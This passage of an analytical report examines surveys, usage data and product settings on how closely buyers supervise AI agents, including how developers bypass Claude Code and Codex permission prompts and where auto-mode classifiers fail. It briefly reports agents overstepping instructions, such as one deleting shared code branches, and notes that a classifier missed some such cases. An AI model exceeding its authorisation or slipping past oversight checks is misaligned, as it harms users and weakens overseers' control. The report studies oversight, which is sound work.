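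Two results suggest tight control: 68% of the systems run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely on human evaluation. Every question was optional, so the first figure is based on 60 systems and the second on only 31. The 74% is 23 of those 31 systems, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

The wording of the question matters more than the sample size. For the first figure, respondents said how many steps an agent could "execute autonomously until user input is required". User input can be an approval, but it can also be a customer's next message. A support assistant that looks up an order, writes a reply and waits for the customer has taken only a few steps, even though nobody has supervised it. In about 8% of systems, the main user was other software.

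For the second figure, respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in the quality of their system's output. The human methods included expert review, crowdsourced feedback and red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail. A team that tests an agent thoroughly before launch and then lets it work alone could therefore count towards the 74%. About half of the systems (52%) also used AI models to evaluate output.

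Neither figure shows whether control tightens as the stakes rise, because Pan and colleagues do not break them down by the harm an error could do. They did ask what determines how many steps an agent may take, but the possible answers were the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's planning, preset limits and "I do not know". None of these let an engineer say that a limit was low because mistakes would be expensive.

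In interviews, teams said they released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less damage and someone was on hand to catch them. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything. One of these agents investigates outages and proposes a plan, which engineers then carry out. Systems that deal with customers had tighter restrictions, including mandatory approval at critical steps. This fits the optimists' claim that buyers control agents more tightly when the stakes are higher, although the teams did so mainly by limiting what an agent could access and less by having a person approve its actions more often.

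Some teams chose which answers people would review by how likely an error was rather than how serious it would be. In one insurance system, for example, a second AI model scores the agent's answers, and experts review the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest.

When asked to rank their challenges, 38% of the engineers put technical performance, including reliability, first, compared with 17% for compliance and user trust and 3% for transparency and governance. This suggests that much of the control in 2025 was a response to unreliable agents, though Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate design principle. Their study can't settle this because it covers only a few months, when the leading models were OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and newer models have since overtaken both.

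### The public

Individuals also buy agents, for example to book flights or manage money. Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI, recruited through the researchers' own networks and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas of life. The researchers asked them to suppose that an AI system could do the task completely, and then asked, "how much of the task would you want it to do?" Participants answered on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

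Travel scored highest, at 2.40, compared with 1.95 for physical health and 1.51 for mental health. Optimists would expect this order, but the gap between travel and physical health is only about a ninth of the scale. Other results fit less well. Creative work scored 1.93, slightly below physical health, although mistakes in creative work do less harm. Personal finance (2.07) scored almost the same as household management (2.09).

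Wheeler and colleagues also measured stakes more directly, by asking participants to rate how much each task affected their own long-term well-being or identity and how much it affected people they cared about. Neither rating predicted how much participants wanted to delegate once the analysis accounted for other factors. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor. One extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with about half a point more desire to delegate.

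This is weaker evidence against the optimists than it appears. The analysis held trust constant, but people may trust an agent less because a task is serious, in which case holding trust constant removes part of the effect of stakes. The analysis also compared tasks only within the same area of life, so it leaves out the difference in stakes between booking a flight and treating an illness.

Participants who wanted any automation then described in their own words how the AI should do the task. In about 48% of the usable answers, they wanted the AI to carry out the task itself, while in 9% they explicitly asked to review, approve or override what it did. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming". More people would probably have mentioned approval if asked about it.

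The median participant in the survey would pay $5 a month for an automated version of a task. The survey had no question about how much more they would pay for a version with a human check, which would have directly tested whether buyers want oversight enough to pay for it.

### Software developers

Developers have used agents more than almost any other group, so their preferences are less hypothetical. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools and employs two of the paper's authors. Of the 8,000 people emailed, 448 gave answers detailed enough to use. For each kind of work, the developers described where they wanted AI "to play the biggest role" over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle.

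Three AI models then sorted the 1,535 answers by the highest level of autonomy each developer would accept. Human researchers checked a sample and agreed closely with the models. The levels ran as follows:

1. AI has no role.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer does the work.
3. AI produces the work, which takes effect only after the developer approves it.
4. AI decides and acts, and the developer can veto.
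5. AI works alone.

The developers' median answer was level 3, and 74% of answers were at that level or below. Another 10% were at level 4, which replaces mandatory approval with a veto, and 16% were at level 5, which is full automation.

Some developers explicitly said they wanted AI to have less autonomy when the stakes were higher. One did not want it to make "final judgment calls on ambiguous or high-stakes decisions". The statistics show a less regular pattern. Developers accepted less autonomy for design and planning than for writing code, and one explained that design mistakes can derail entire projects. But they accepted more autonomy for the group of tasks that includes testing, code review and security. Many saw AI there as an extra safeguard, and people already check the results as part of the work. Developers most resisted AI in mentoring, communication and learning, often because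 they valued the human relationship.

Choudhuri and colleagues also asked how important each task was and how accountable the developer felt for it. Importance had no measurable effect on how much autonomy developers accepted, and accountability had a modest effect. If a developer had a 50% chance of letting AI produce the work, feeling one standard deviation more accountable would lower it to about 45%. Accountability had no clear effect on whether developers would then give up mandatory approval. They were more willing to do so when the work was demanding and less willing when they identified with it. One developer said "there is simply too much work to do". This fits the basic inequality, since approving work takes time and a busy person's time is worth more.

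These are wishes about the future, but *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the survey of coding-agent users, covers current habits. In August and September 2026, the 203 developers surveyed rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). High autonomy (a 4 or 5) was most common in testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least common in security and compliance (39%) and planning (34%).

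Autonomy varied much more between developers than between types of activity. The developer's general habits explained 27.6% of the variation, and the type of activity explained 2.1%. A cautious developer tends to supervise even documentation closely, while a relaxed one tends to give agents wide autonomy even on security. Tool design may contribute, because many agents apply one set of permissions to a whole session or project.

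However, the 2.1% does not measure the effect of stakes, because testing a game and testing a pacemaker count as the same activity. Neither general habits nor the type of activity explained the remaining 70%, part of which could reflect developers adjusting to the stakes of a particular project.

Developers in the survey who worked on higher-stakes systems generally did not report reviewing agents' actions more closely. About a third of the developers (65) worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, and for six of seven types of agent action, they reported approving without close review more often than the others did. Some of those approvals may have been for familiar, harmless actions, and the survey did not record how many requests each person received.

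When developers were asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, 66% of those who answered mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned at least one of the following: limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of its actions, or a way to undo them. More reliable agents alone would therefore satisfy some developers but not all. Limits and a way to undo mistakes give developers control without requiring a person to approve each step.

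The same survey also shows how far practice can be from stated policy. Of the developers surveyed, 65% said agents should pause and check in for changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions. Yet 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Fewer did so when agents wanted to read passwords and other sensitive files (21%) or use the internet or connected tools (36%), so developers do take somewhat more care with some dangerous actions. But a company could truthfully tell KPMG that a person approves every risky action, even if that person often approves without checking.

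## Usage records: how autonomy varies with risk and over time

AI providers have evidence that surveys of buyers lack, because their computers record every action an agent takes with their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several studies of these records. Most of the agent actions in the studies carry little risk, and most appear to involve a person. The studies show much less clearly whether people supervise the risky actions more closely.

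### Risk and autonomy in a million actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls. A tool call is one use of a tool by an agent, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. The calls date from late 2025 and early 2026 and are a random sample from Anthropic's public API, which thousands of customers use to build Claude into their own software.

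Claude rated each call for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant an error would have no consequences, and a 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy score was low if the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions and high if it seemed to be working independently. Anthropic set no rigid criteria for each level, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging a single one.

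About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is a maximum. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes saw a person where there was none. For example, it might mistake the writer of a message that an agent was screening for someone steering the agent. So roughly 270,000 of the calls, and probably more, had no person visibly involved.

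Anthropic sampled individual calls, not whole jobs, so the 0.8% doesn't show how many jobs include an irreversible action. Suppose that in every job, a coding agent makes 199 edits and tests, then emails customers to announce the new version. Only 0.5% of its calls would be irreversible, but every job would include one. The optimists' claim is mostly about that last step, and the study does not report how often a person approved the irreversible calls.

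Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their risk and autonomy scores to see whether the two go together. Few clusters scored high on both. The table shows some of the clusters with extreme scores.

| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting hidden code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
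| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that a system is still running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Apart from the top row, these clusters fit the pattern the optimists expect, with agents given little autonomy around chemicals and medical records and much more for meeting reminders. But Anthropic chose the clusters because they were extreme in either risk or autonomy, and choosing examples that way can make two unrelated scales look opposed.

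The scarcity of clusters with both high risk and high autonomy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the vast majority of the actions were low-risk. If one cluster in ten were risky and three in ten were highly autonomous, only three in a hundred would be both, even if buyers ignored risk when deciding how much freedom to give an agent. Testing the optimists' claim would require comparing autonomy in risky clusters with autonomy in safe ones, but Anthropic published a chart of the clusters without a measure of how closely the risk and autonomy scores are related.

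Some of the riskiest actions may not have been real. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests, and it could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades went through. Removing the tests would leave even fewer clusters with high risk and high autonomy, which would support the view that buyers keep tighter control when the stakes are higher. But Anthropic also excluded clusters with too few calls or customers, so a hospital with an unusual and dangerous use for an agent would not appear, whether it supervised the agent closely or loosely.

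### Complex tasks and high-stakes tasks

The study found less human involvement on complex tasks, which seems to go against the optimists. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of tool calls had some human involvement, compared with only 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or searching independently for unknown security flaws. The share of calls with no human involvement was therefore about two and a half times as high on the complex tasks (33% against 13%).

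However, the result does not show that buyers supervise dangerous work less closely, because complex tasks are not necessarily high-stakes. A student's hobby compiler may take an agent thousands of steps and harm nobody if it fails. Changing one digit of an account number is a very simple task, but it can send the deposit for a house to a stranger.

Anthropic suggests two reasons for the gap. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence. The first reason fits the basic inequality, because ten times as many steps require ten times as many reviews, while the loss if the project fails may be no larger.

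Some work, such as rebuilding a bank's payment system, is both complex and dangerous. If buyers supervise more when the stakes rise but less when a task has more steps, they could end up supervising such a project either more or less closely. Comparing risky and safe calls of similar complexity would help separate the two effects.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic can see more of what happens in Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it can follow each session from start to finish. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can also let Claude approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

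More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in only when there is a problem is probably sensible for most programming, where people can test the result and undo it, but it is a weaker control over irreversible actions because the user may interrupt too late.

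Many of the interruptions also had little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about 32%, and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7%, they had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, they correct or inform the agent in roughly 3% of turns.

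The rise in automatic approval may partly reflect which users stay. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Others may have changed a default setting that never suited them.

Claude initiated some of the oversight. It stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, so these pauses are partly Anthropic's choice and are poor evidence of how much oversight buyers want, although a buyer might prefer Claude because of them.

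The longest periods of independent work grew between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth across model releases. It infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also coming to trust the agent more and trying more ambitious projects.

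The persistence test depends partly on whether users had evidence that the agent deserved this trust. The best sign that they did comes from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The optimists expect control to loosen in this way. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and a success rate does not measure how serious the remaining failures were.

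Skilled users also delegate more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about five actions and wrote about 600 words per instruction from a novice, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words per instruction from an expert.

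Greater autonomy is less worrying if it goes to the people best able to spot mistakes, and the experts' sessions did succeed more often. But experts also have five times as much text to check after each instruction, and the study does not measure how carefully they read it. The study also leaves out sessions that ran without a user present, where oversight is most likely to be missing. Anthropic describes these sessions as a substantial share of activity.

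Anthropic concludes from its February study that governments should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. The company benefits when customers use agents more, so its recommendation deserves more caution than its measurements. It also warns that the shift towards monitoring may be slower in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work may take much more effort than testing software.

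### Assisted and automated work

Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports that began in 2025, tracks how people divide work with Claude in all kinds of jobs. Claude sorts conversations into five types, which Anthropic groups into automation and augmentation.

| Type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task, such as translating a document | Automation |
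| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then asks for changes to the result | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through the task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude for feedback on the user's own work | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks Claude to explain something | Augmentation |

These categories describe who does the work, not who checks it. A lawyer who asks Claude to translate a contract and then compares every clause with the original has automated the task but still supervises it closely. In validation, which counts as augmentation, the AI checks the person's work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* is therefore misleading in treating augmentation as human oversight.

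With that caution, the Index shows a large difference between individuals using the chat product, Claude.ai, and customers using the API. The chat figures for the first report come from Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025). Those for November 2025 and February 2026 come from PYMNTS and the marketing news site PPC Land. The other entries come from Anthropic's reports of September 2025, January 2026 and March 2026.

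| Data | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| First report, 2025 | 43% automation, 57% augmentation | Not covered |
| August 2025 | About 50% automation | 77% automation |
| November 2025 | 45% automation, 52% augmentation | Mostly automation |
| February 2026 | 53% augmentation | Automation "decreased sharply" |

Chat use shifted towards automation during 2025 and then partly back. The rise came largely from directive conversations, which grew from 27% to 39% of the total by the September 2025 report. The later changes are small enough that new users could explain them. Between November and February, for instance, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of chat conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

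The fall in API automation is more surprising, but it is weak evidence that companies took back control. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report*, Claude Code had come to make up a large share of API traffic, and it splits a coding job into many small calls that count as separate tasks. PPC Land attributes the fall to this kind of change in how workflows are classified. A company could have contributed to the drop without changing how it supervised its agents.

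Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) replaced the earlier one-week samples with continuous sampling and rated how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), so its main results do not directly extend the earlier series. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The average difference was 0.37 points.

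About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more when they produced the same kind of output. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork but a single instruction in Claude Code. More capable models do not fully explain this, because a gap of 0.26 points remained when both products used a Sonnet model. The stakes of a blog post hardly depend on which product the author uses, so much of the variation in autonomy seems to come from the product's design and the people it attracts.

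### Differences between occupations and sectors

The *Economic Index* matches conversations to occupations, which allows a rough check of whether people stay more involved in valuable work. In the June 2026 report, users took 1.53 times as many turns in tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations as in tasks from the lowest-paid third, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn. People therefore stayed involved in the valuable tasks even as Claude did more of the work.

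Pay is a poor measure of stakes, so this is only mildly encouraging for the optimists. A marketing manager may earn more than a pharmacist, whose mistake could kill someone. More turns can also mean that a task is long or that Claude keeps misunderstanding it. The autonomy score has a similar weakness. Calculations and translations score low because they leave Claude little to decide, so a drug dose calculation would probably score low even if nobody checked the answer.

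Buyers use better models for more valuable work. Anthropic found that for each additional $10 in the hourly wage attached to a task, the share of conversations using Opus, then its most capable class of model, rose by 1.5 percentage points in chat and 2.8 points in the API, where customers automate the most. This fits the possibility that buyers respond to higher stakes by paying for a more reliable agent instead of more human review, though wages measure the value of the work and not the harm from an error.

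Evidence on sectors other than software is thin. Software accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study, while finance, customer service, sales and other fields each accounted for a few percent at most. But the shares of API traffic for sales outreach and for automated trading and market operations at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026. Customer service, including support for payments and billing, was already common in automated API workflows.

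People may still make some of the high-stakes decisions in automated trading. Anthropic's description of this use includes monitoring markets, proposing specific investments and informing traders of market conditions. PPC Land says a person is largely absent from individual interactions in this and the other growing use. But a trader may still decide whether to buy an investment that an agent proposes, even if no person took part in the agent's conversation with Claude.

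The link between experience and control also differs by product. In chat, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks, and more likely to work through them with Claude. Experienced Claude Code users, however, approved more actions automatically. These figures don't show that people always loosen control as they get used to AI, although the chat figures compare different people, and early adopters may have been more collaborative from the start.

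### Reviews that the provider cannot see

In the trading example, the trader's decision would happen outside Anthropic's records, as does much software review. A developer may let an agent write code without approving any of its actions, and a colleague may then read every line before the company releases it. Anthropic's data would show a highly autonomous agent, even though a person checked all of its work.

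These reviews seem to be common and time-consuming. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which coding agents greatly increased the amount of code but not the amount of software the firms shipped. Review times rose by 49% and requests for review nearly doubled, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an article on the same study. Human review cancelled out the time developers saved by writing code faster.

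These firms kept reviewing code after agents made it cheaper to produce, which supports both the optimists and the economists who expect checking to remain expensive while the work itself gets cheaper. A firm that puts all of its savings into review has a strong reason to look for ways to review less. The figures do not show whether reviewers spent the extra time on the riskiest code or whether they caught more errors.

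Provider records can also overstate human control, because a person may appear in the conversation without having any power over the agent, like a customer who asks an AI support agent for a refund. Anthropic's records also cover only its own customers. Businesses that chose another provider, or that run an open model on their own computers for security reasons, may be more or less cautious.

### AI companies as their own customers

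AI companies can see more of the process when their own staff use the agents. These companies are also an important test of the optimists' claim, because errors in building a powerful AI system could harm many people outside the company.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development but that people remained involved, and it found no significant end-to-end acceleration. The news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code.

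In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate was based on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic's 26% and the remaining 12% of code changes at Google DeepMind measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic gives its agents twice as much freedom. If Claude plans and runs an experiment while a researcher occasionally redirects it, Anthropic could count the work as led by Claude, and Google DeepMind could count the resulting code as steered by a person, so both figures could be true of the same company. The division of work can change quickly. By Anthropic's estimate, the share led by Claude rose more than twenty-five-fold in six months.

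OpenAI has also delegated a lot of research while keeping the largest decisions for people. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, by OpenAI's account, its agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers worked.

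The optimists would predict this arrangement, in which agents do the routine work and people make the most important decisions. It may also reflect what the agents could not yet do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs AI models. When agents fail this often, a company has to keep people involved, whatever it thinks about risk.

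Pressure to reduce human involvement is growing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build its successors. A laboratory that slows its agents for review now gives up more progress than it would have a year earlier.

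*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by giving researchers more time to check results and better monitoring tools, or widen it by giving them more work to review and less of the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes. To measure the gap, Chan and colleagues recommend that companies record how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, what permissions their agents have, and how many errors reviewers missed. They found little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

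## Software developers who turn off permission prompts

Individual developers can decide how closely to supervise coding agents, so their choices show what people do when approving every action becomes tiresome. Claude Code used to ask permission before each file change and command. By the summer of 2026 many users had found ways to avoid these requests, and in August Anthropic began to replace them with an automatic check.

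### Permission prompts and the ways round them

When Claude Code needs permission, it shows the user the command it is about to run, such as one that deletes a folder, and waits for a yes or no. In Manual mode, Claude Code can read files freely but needs approval for most other actions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A developer can face dozens or hundreds of these decisions in a day.

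| Setting | Who decides | What still needs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | The user, at each prompt | Most changes and commands |
| Allow-rule, or "don't ask again" | The user, once, for a whole kind of command | Commands the rule doesn't cover |
| Bypass mode | Nobody | A few extreme cases, such as deleting the home folder |
| Auto mode | A second AI model, the classifier | Actions the user has reserved, and everything for a while after repeated blocks |

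Allow-rules vary widely in what they permit. A rule that lets Claude run a project's tests is narrow, but one that allows every command beginning with "python" permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Developers have to turn on bypass mode deliberately, using an option with the words "dangerously skip permissions" in its name. Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, where the agent can't reach anything valuable.

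Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that auto mode lets edits inside the project go ahead without a check because developers can review and undo them later. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer go to the classifier. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence whether it approves an action. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. The user starts getting prompts again only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

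OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and by default needs approval only to go outside it. Full Access mode removes the restriction. Since April 2026 users have also had Auto-review, in which a separate AI agent decides whether to allow requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with OpenAI's own use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases, so a person had to step in three times instead of 720. If each approval takes ten seconds, Auto-review saves about two hours.

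### From option to default in six months

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that an administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it. In June Anthropic extended it as an opt-in feature to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. By 10 July every user could choose it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

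From 14 August, new sessions on individual and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already set another default. Enterprise, API and cloud customers still had to opt in. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reason as "giving admins time to review the change".

The delay lasted about six weeks. Release notes from Anthropic (2026) show that auto mode became the default for cloud customers on 25 September and for every provider and plan, including Enterprise, on 28 September. The change applied in both the terminal and the code editor VS Code. Administrators can make Manual the default or remove auto mode. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on individual and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before the change reached them.

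Anthropic made one change that tightened control on 16 October, when it returned some scripted runs to Manual mode. No user is present in these runs to answer a prompt, so Claude Code now refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

### What users did with the prompts

According to Anthropic's August announcement, users approved 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

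Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing any program in a language such as Python. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. Even in the second case, about 24% of all active users had a rule that allowed almost anything.

People who build agents also turn off permission prompts. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of users who let the agent run every command beginning with "python" without asking. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no restrictions. These users work at an AI company, so they probably knew the risks.

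The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. OpenAI's Auto-review, which examines every request it receives, approved 99.1% of them, so a careful person might also approve nearly everything. An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%, and the rise could mean that users paid less attention or that Claude proposed fewer bad commands. A trial in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands is better evidence of inattention.

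The 62% figure combines very different people. It may include both a developer who silenced the prompt for a harmless test command and one who removed every check on a computer holding customer data. The bypass figure is more informative, because those users had to turn the prompts off themselves. But it counts sessions, not people, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the sessions ran inside an isolated container. A bypass session in a container with nothing valuable in it may be safer than a Manual session on a laptop with access to the company's servers.

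All these figures come from a company explaining why it was about to replace the prompts. They are still better evidence of preferences than later figures on auto mode could be, because many people will be in auto mode without ever having changed a setting.

### Why plans get more attention than commands

Claude Code can also write a plan before it changes anything and ask the user to approve it. Users rejected 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

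People who click through prompts are therefore still willing to disagree with the agent, but they do it when reviewing plans, where their attention is more useful. In terms of the basic inequality, reading a plan takes little effort per action, because one plan may determine the next two hundred actions. The developer also has a good chance of noticing what is wrong with it, because it is in plain language and they know what the software is for. A single command may be hard to interpret without knowing why the agent proposed it.

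The two rates measure different kinds of refusal, though. At the end of a plan, Anthropic offers two ways to approve and one to keep planning, so a user who likes most of the plan but wants a different database has to reject it. Much of the 39% is probably ordinary editing of this kind. Users who refuse a command are more often trying to stop the agent from doing something.

Checking plans also protects mainly against wasted work. In an incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and deleted them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. "Clean up old branches" would look harmless in a plan because the danger was in the specific command, and people check commands least.

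### Do people keep the prompts for dangerous work?

Anthropic did not break down approvals by how harmful an action could be, so readers can't tell from its figures whether users read a request to delete a database more carefully than a request to run a test. The tools also make it tedious to treat the two differently, because a Manual session interrupts the user for trivial commands as well as dangerous ones.

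A developer who wanted prompts only for dangerous commands could write an "ask" rule, which forces a prompt for a chosen command, such as one that publishes code, even in auto mode. The number of people who write such rules would be some of the best evidence on whether buyers want tighter control when the stakes are higher, but Anthropic's announcement included a count of allow-rules and not of ask rules.

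Anthropic designed auto mode to control riskier actions more tightly. By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, database migrations, mass deletion in cloud storage and changes to system access. It allows local file changes and the installation of software the project already lists. A user can lift many of the blocks, but only by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" (overwrite the code's shared history) is not enough unless the user also names the branch.

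So a person is still supposed to authorise a dangerous step, but in the instructions instead of at a prompt. The weak point is the classifier's judgement of what the user authorised. In Anthropic's early tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague instruction as consent.

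Anthropic's advice is stricter than its default. When it announced the August change, it still recommended that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on), but it leaves that choice to them.

### What companies and regulated firms set

Anthropic said the six-week wait for Enterprise customers was to give administrators time, and it had said from the start that the default would change for these customers too. The wait is therefore weak evidence that these organisations, which may have more to lose, wanted extra caution. The August figures predate the change, so they can't show how many companies have since turned auto mode off.

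Health data gets a more lasting exception. Organisations that handle patients' medical information protected by HIPAA, an American law, can apply a special configuration that brings Claude Code under their legal agreement with Anthropic. Their sessions then start in Manual mode. Users can still switch to auto mode or even bypass mode, so the exception changes the default but doesn't make approvals mandatory. It also depends on a legal category, not on the harm a particular action could do.

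Some regulated firms go further and keep the agent off. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide to Anthropic's agent for office work, describes three approaches based on conversations with security teams. Regulated industries and teams still waiting for a health-data agreement leave Cowork off, most enterprises allow Manual or Auto, and innovation teams with less sensitive work have the loosest settings. This is roughly the order the optimists would predict. However, Harmonic Security sells security products and gives no count of firms, and a team waiting for a legal agreement may be following the law more than its own preference. The guide also does not cover Claude Code.

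In Anthropic's customer stories, by contrast, the payroll company Gusto and the health care company Garner Health both run auto mode by default, and Garner Health set it for all 550 employees. Both handle sensitive data, though Anthropic chose them as success stories. Gusto's reason was that approval fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely, so the realistic alternative to auto mode's classifier was often no check at all. Since mid-May, the classifier has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions.

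OpenAI uses its own product, Codex, with loose approvals but firm limits. Its published settings for staff turn on Auto-review, forbid Full Access and, according to OpenAI, require approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes how other companies can impose similar limits that employees can't override. A company that combines Auto-review with such limits has given up most human approvals but still restricts what a mistake can affect.

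### The reward for fewer interruptions

Anthropic says that at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. That would be a large gain for a software company to get from one setting, and keeping the prompts would mean giving it up.

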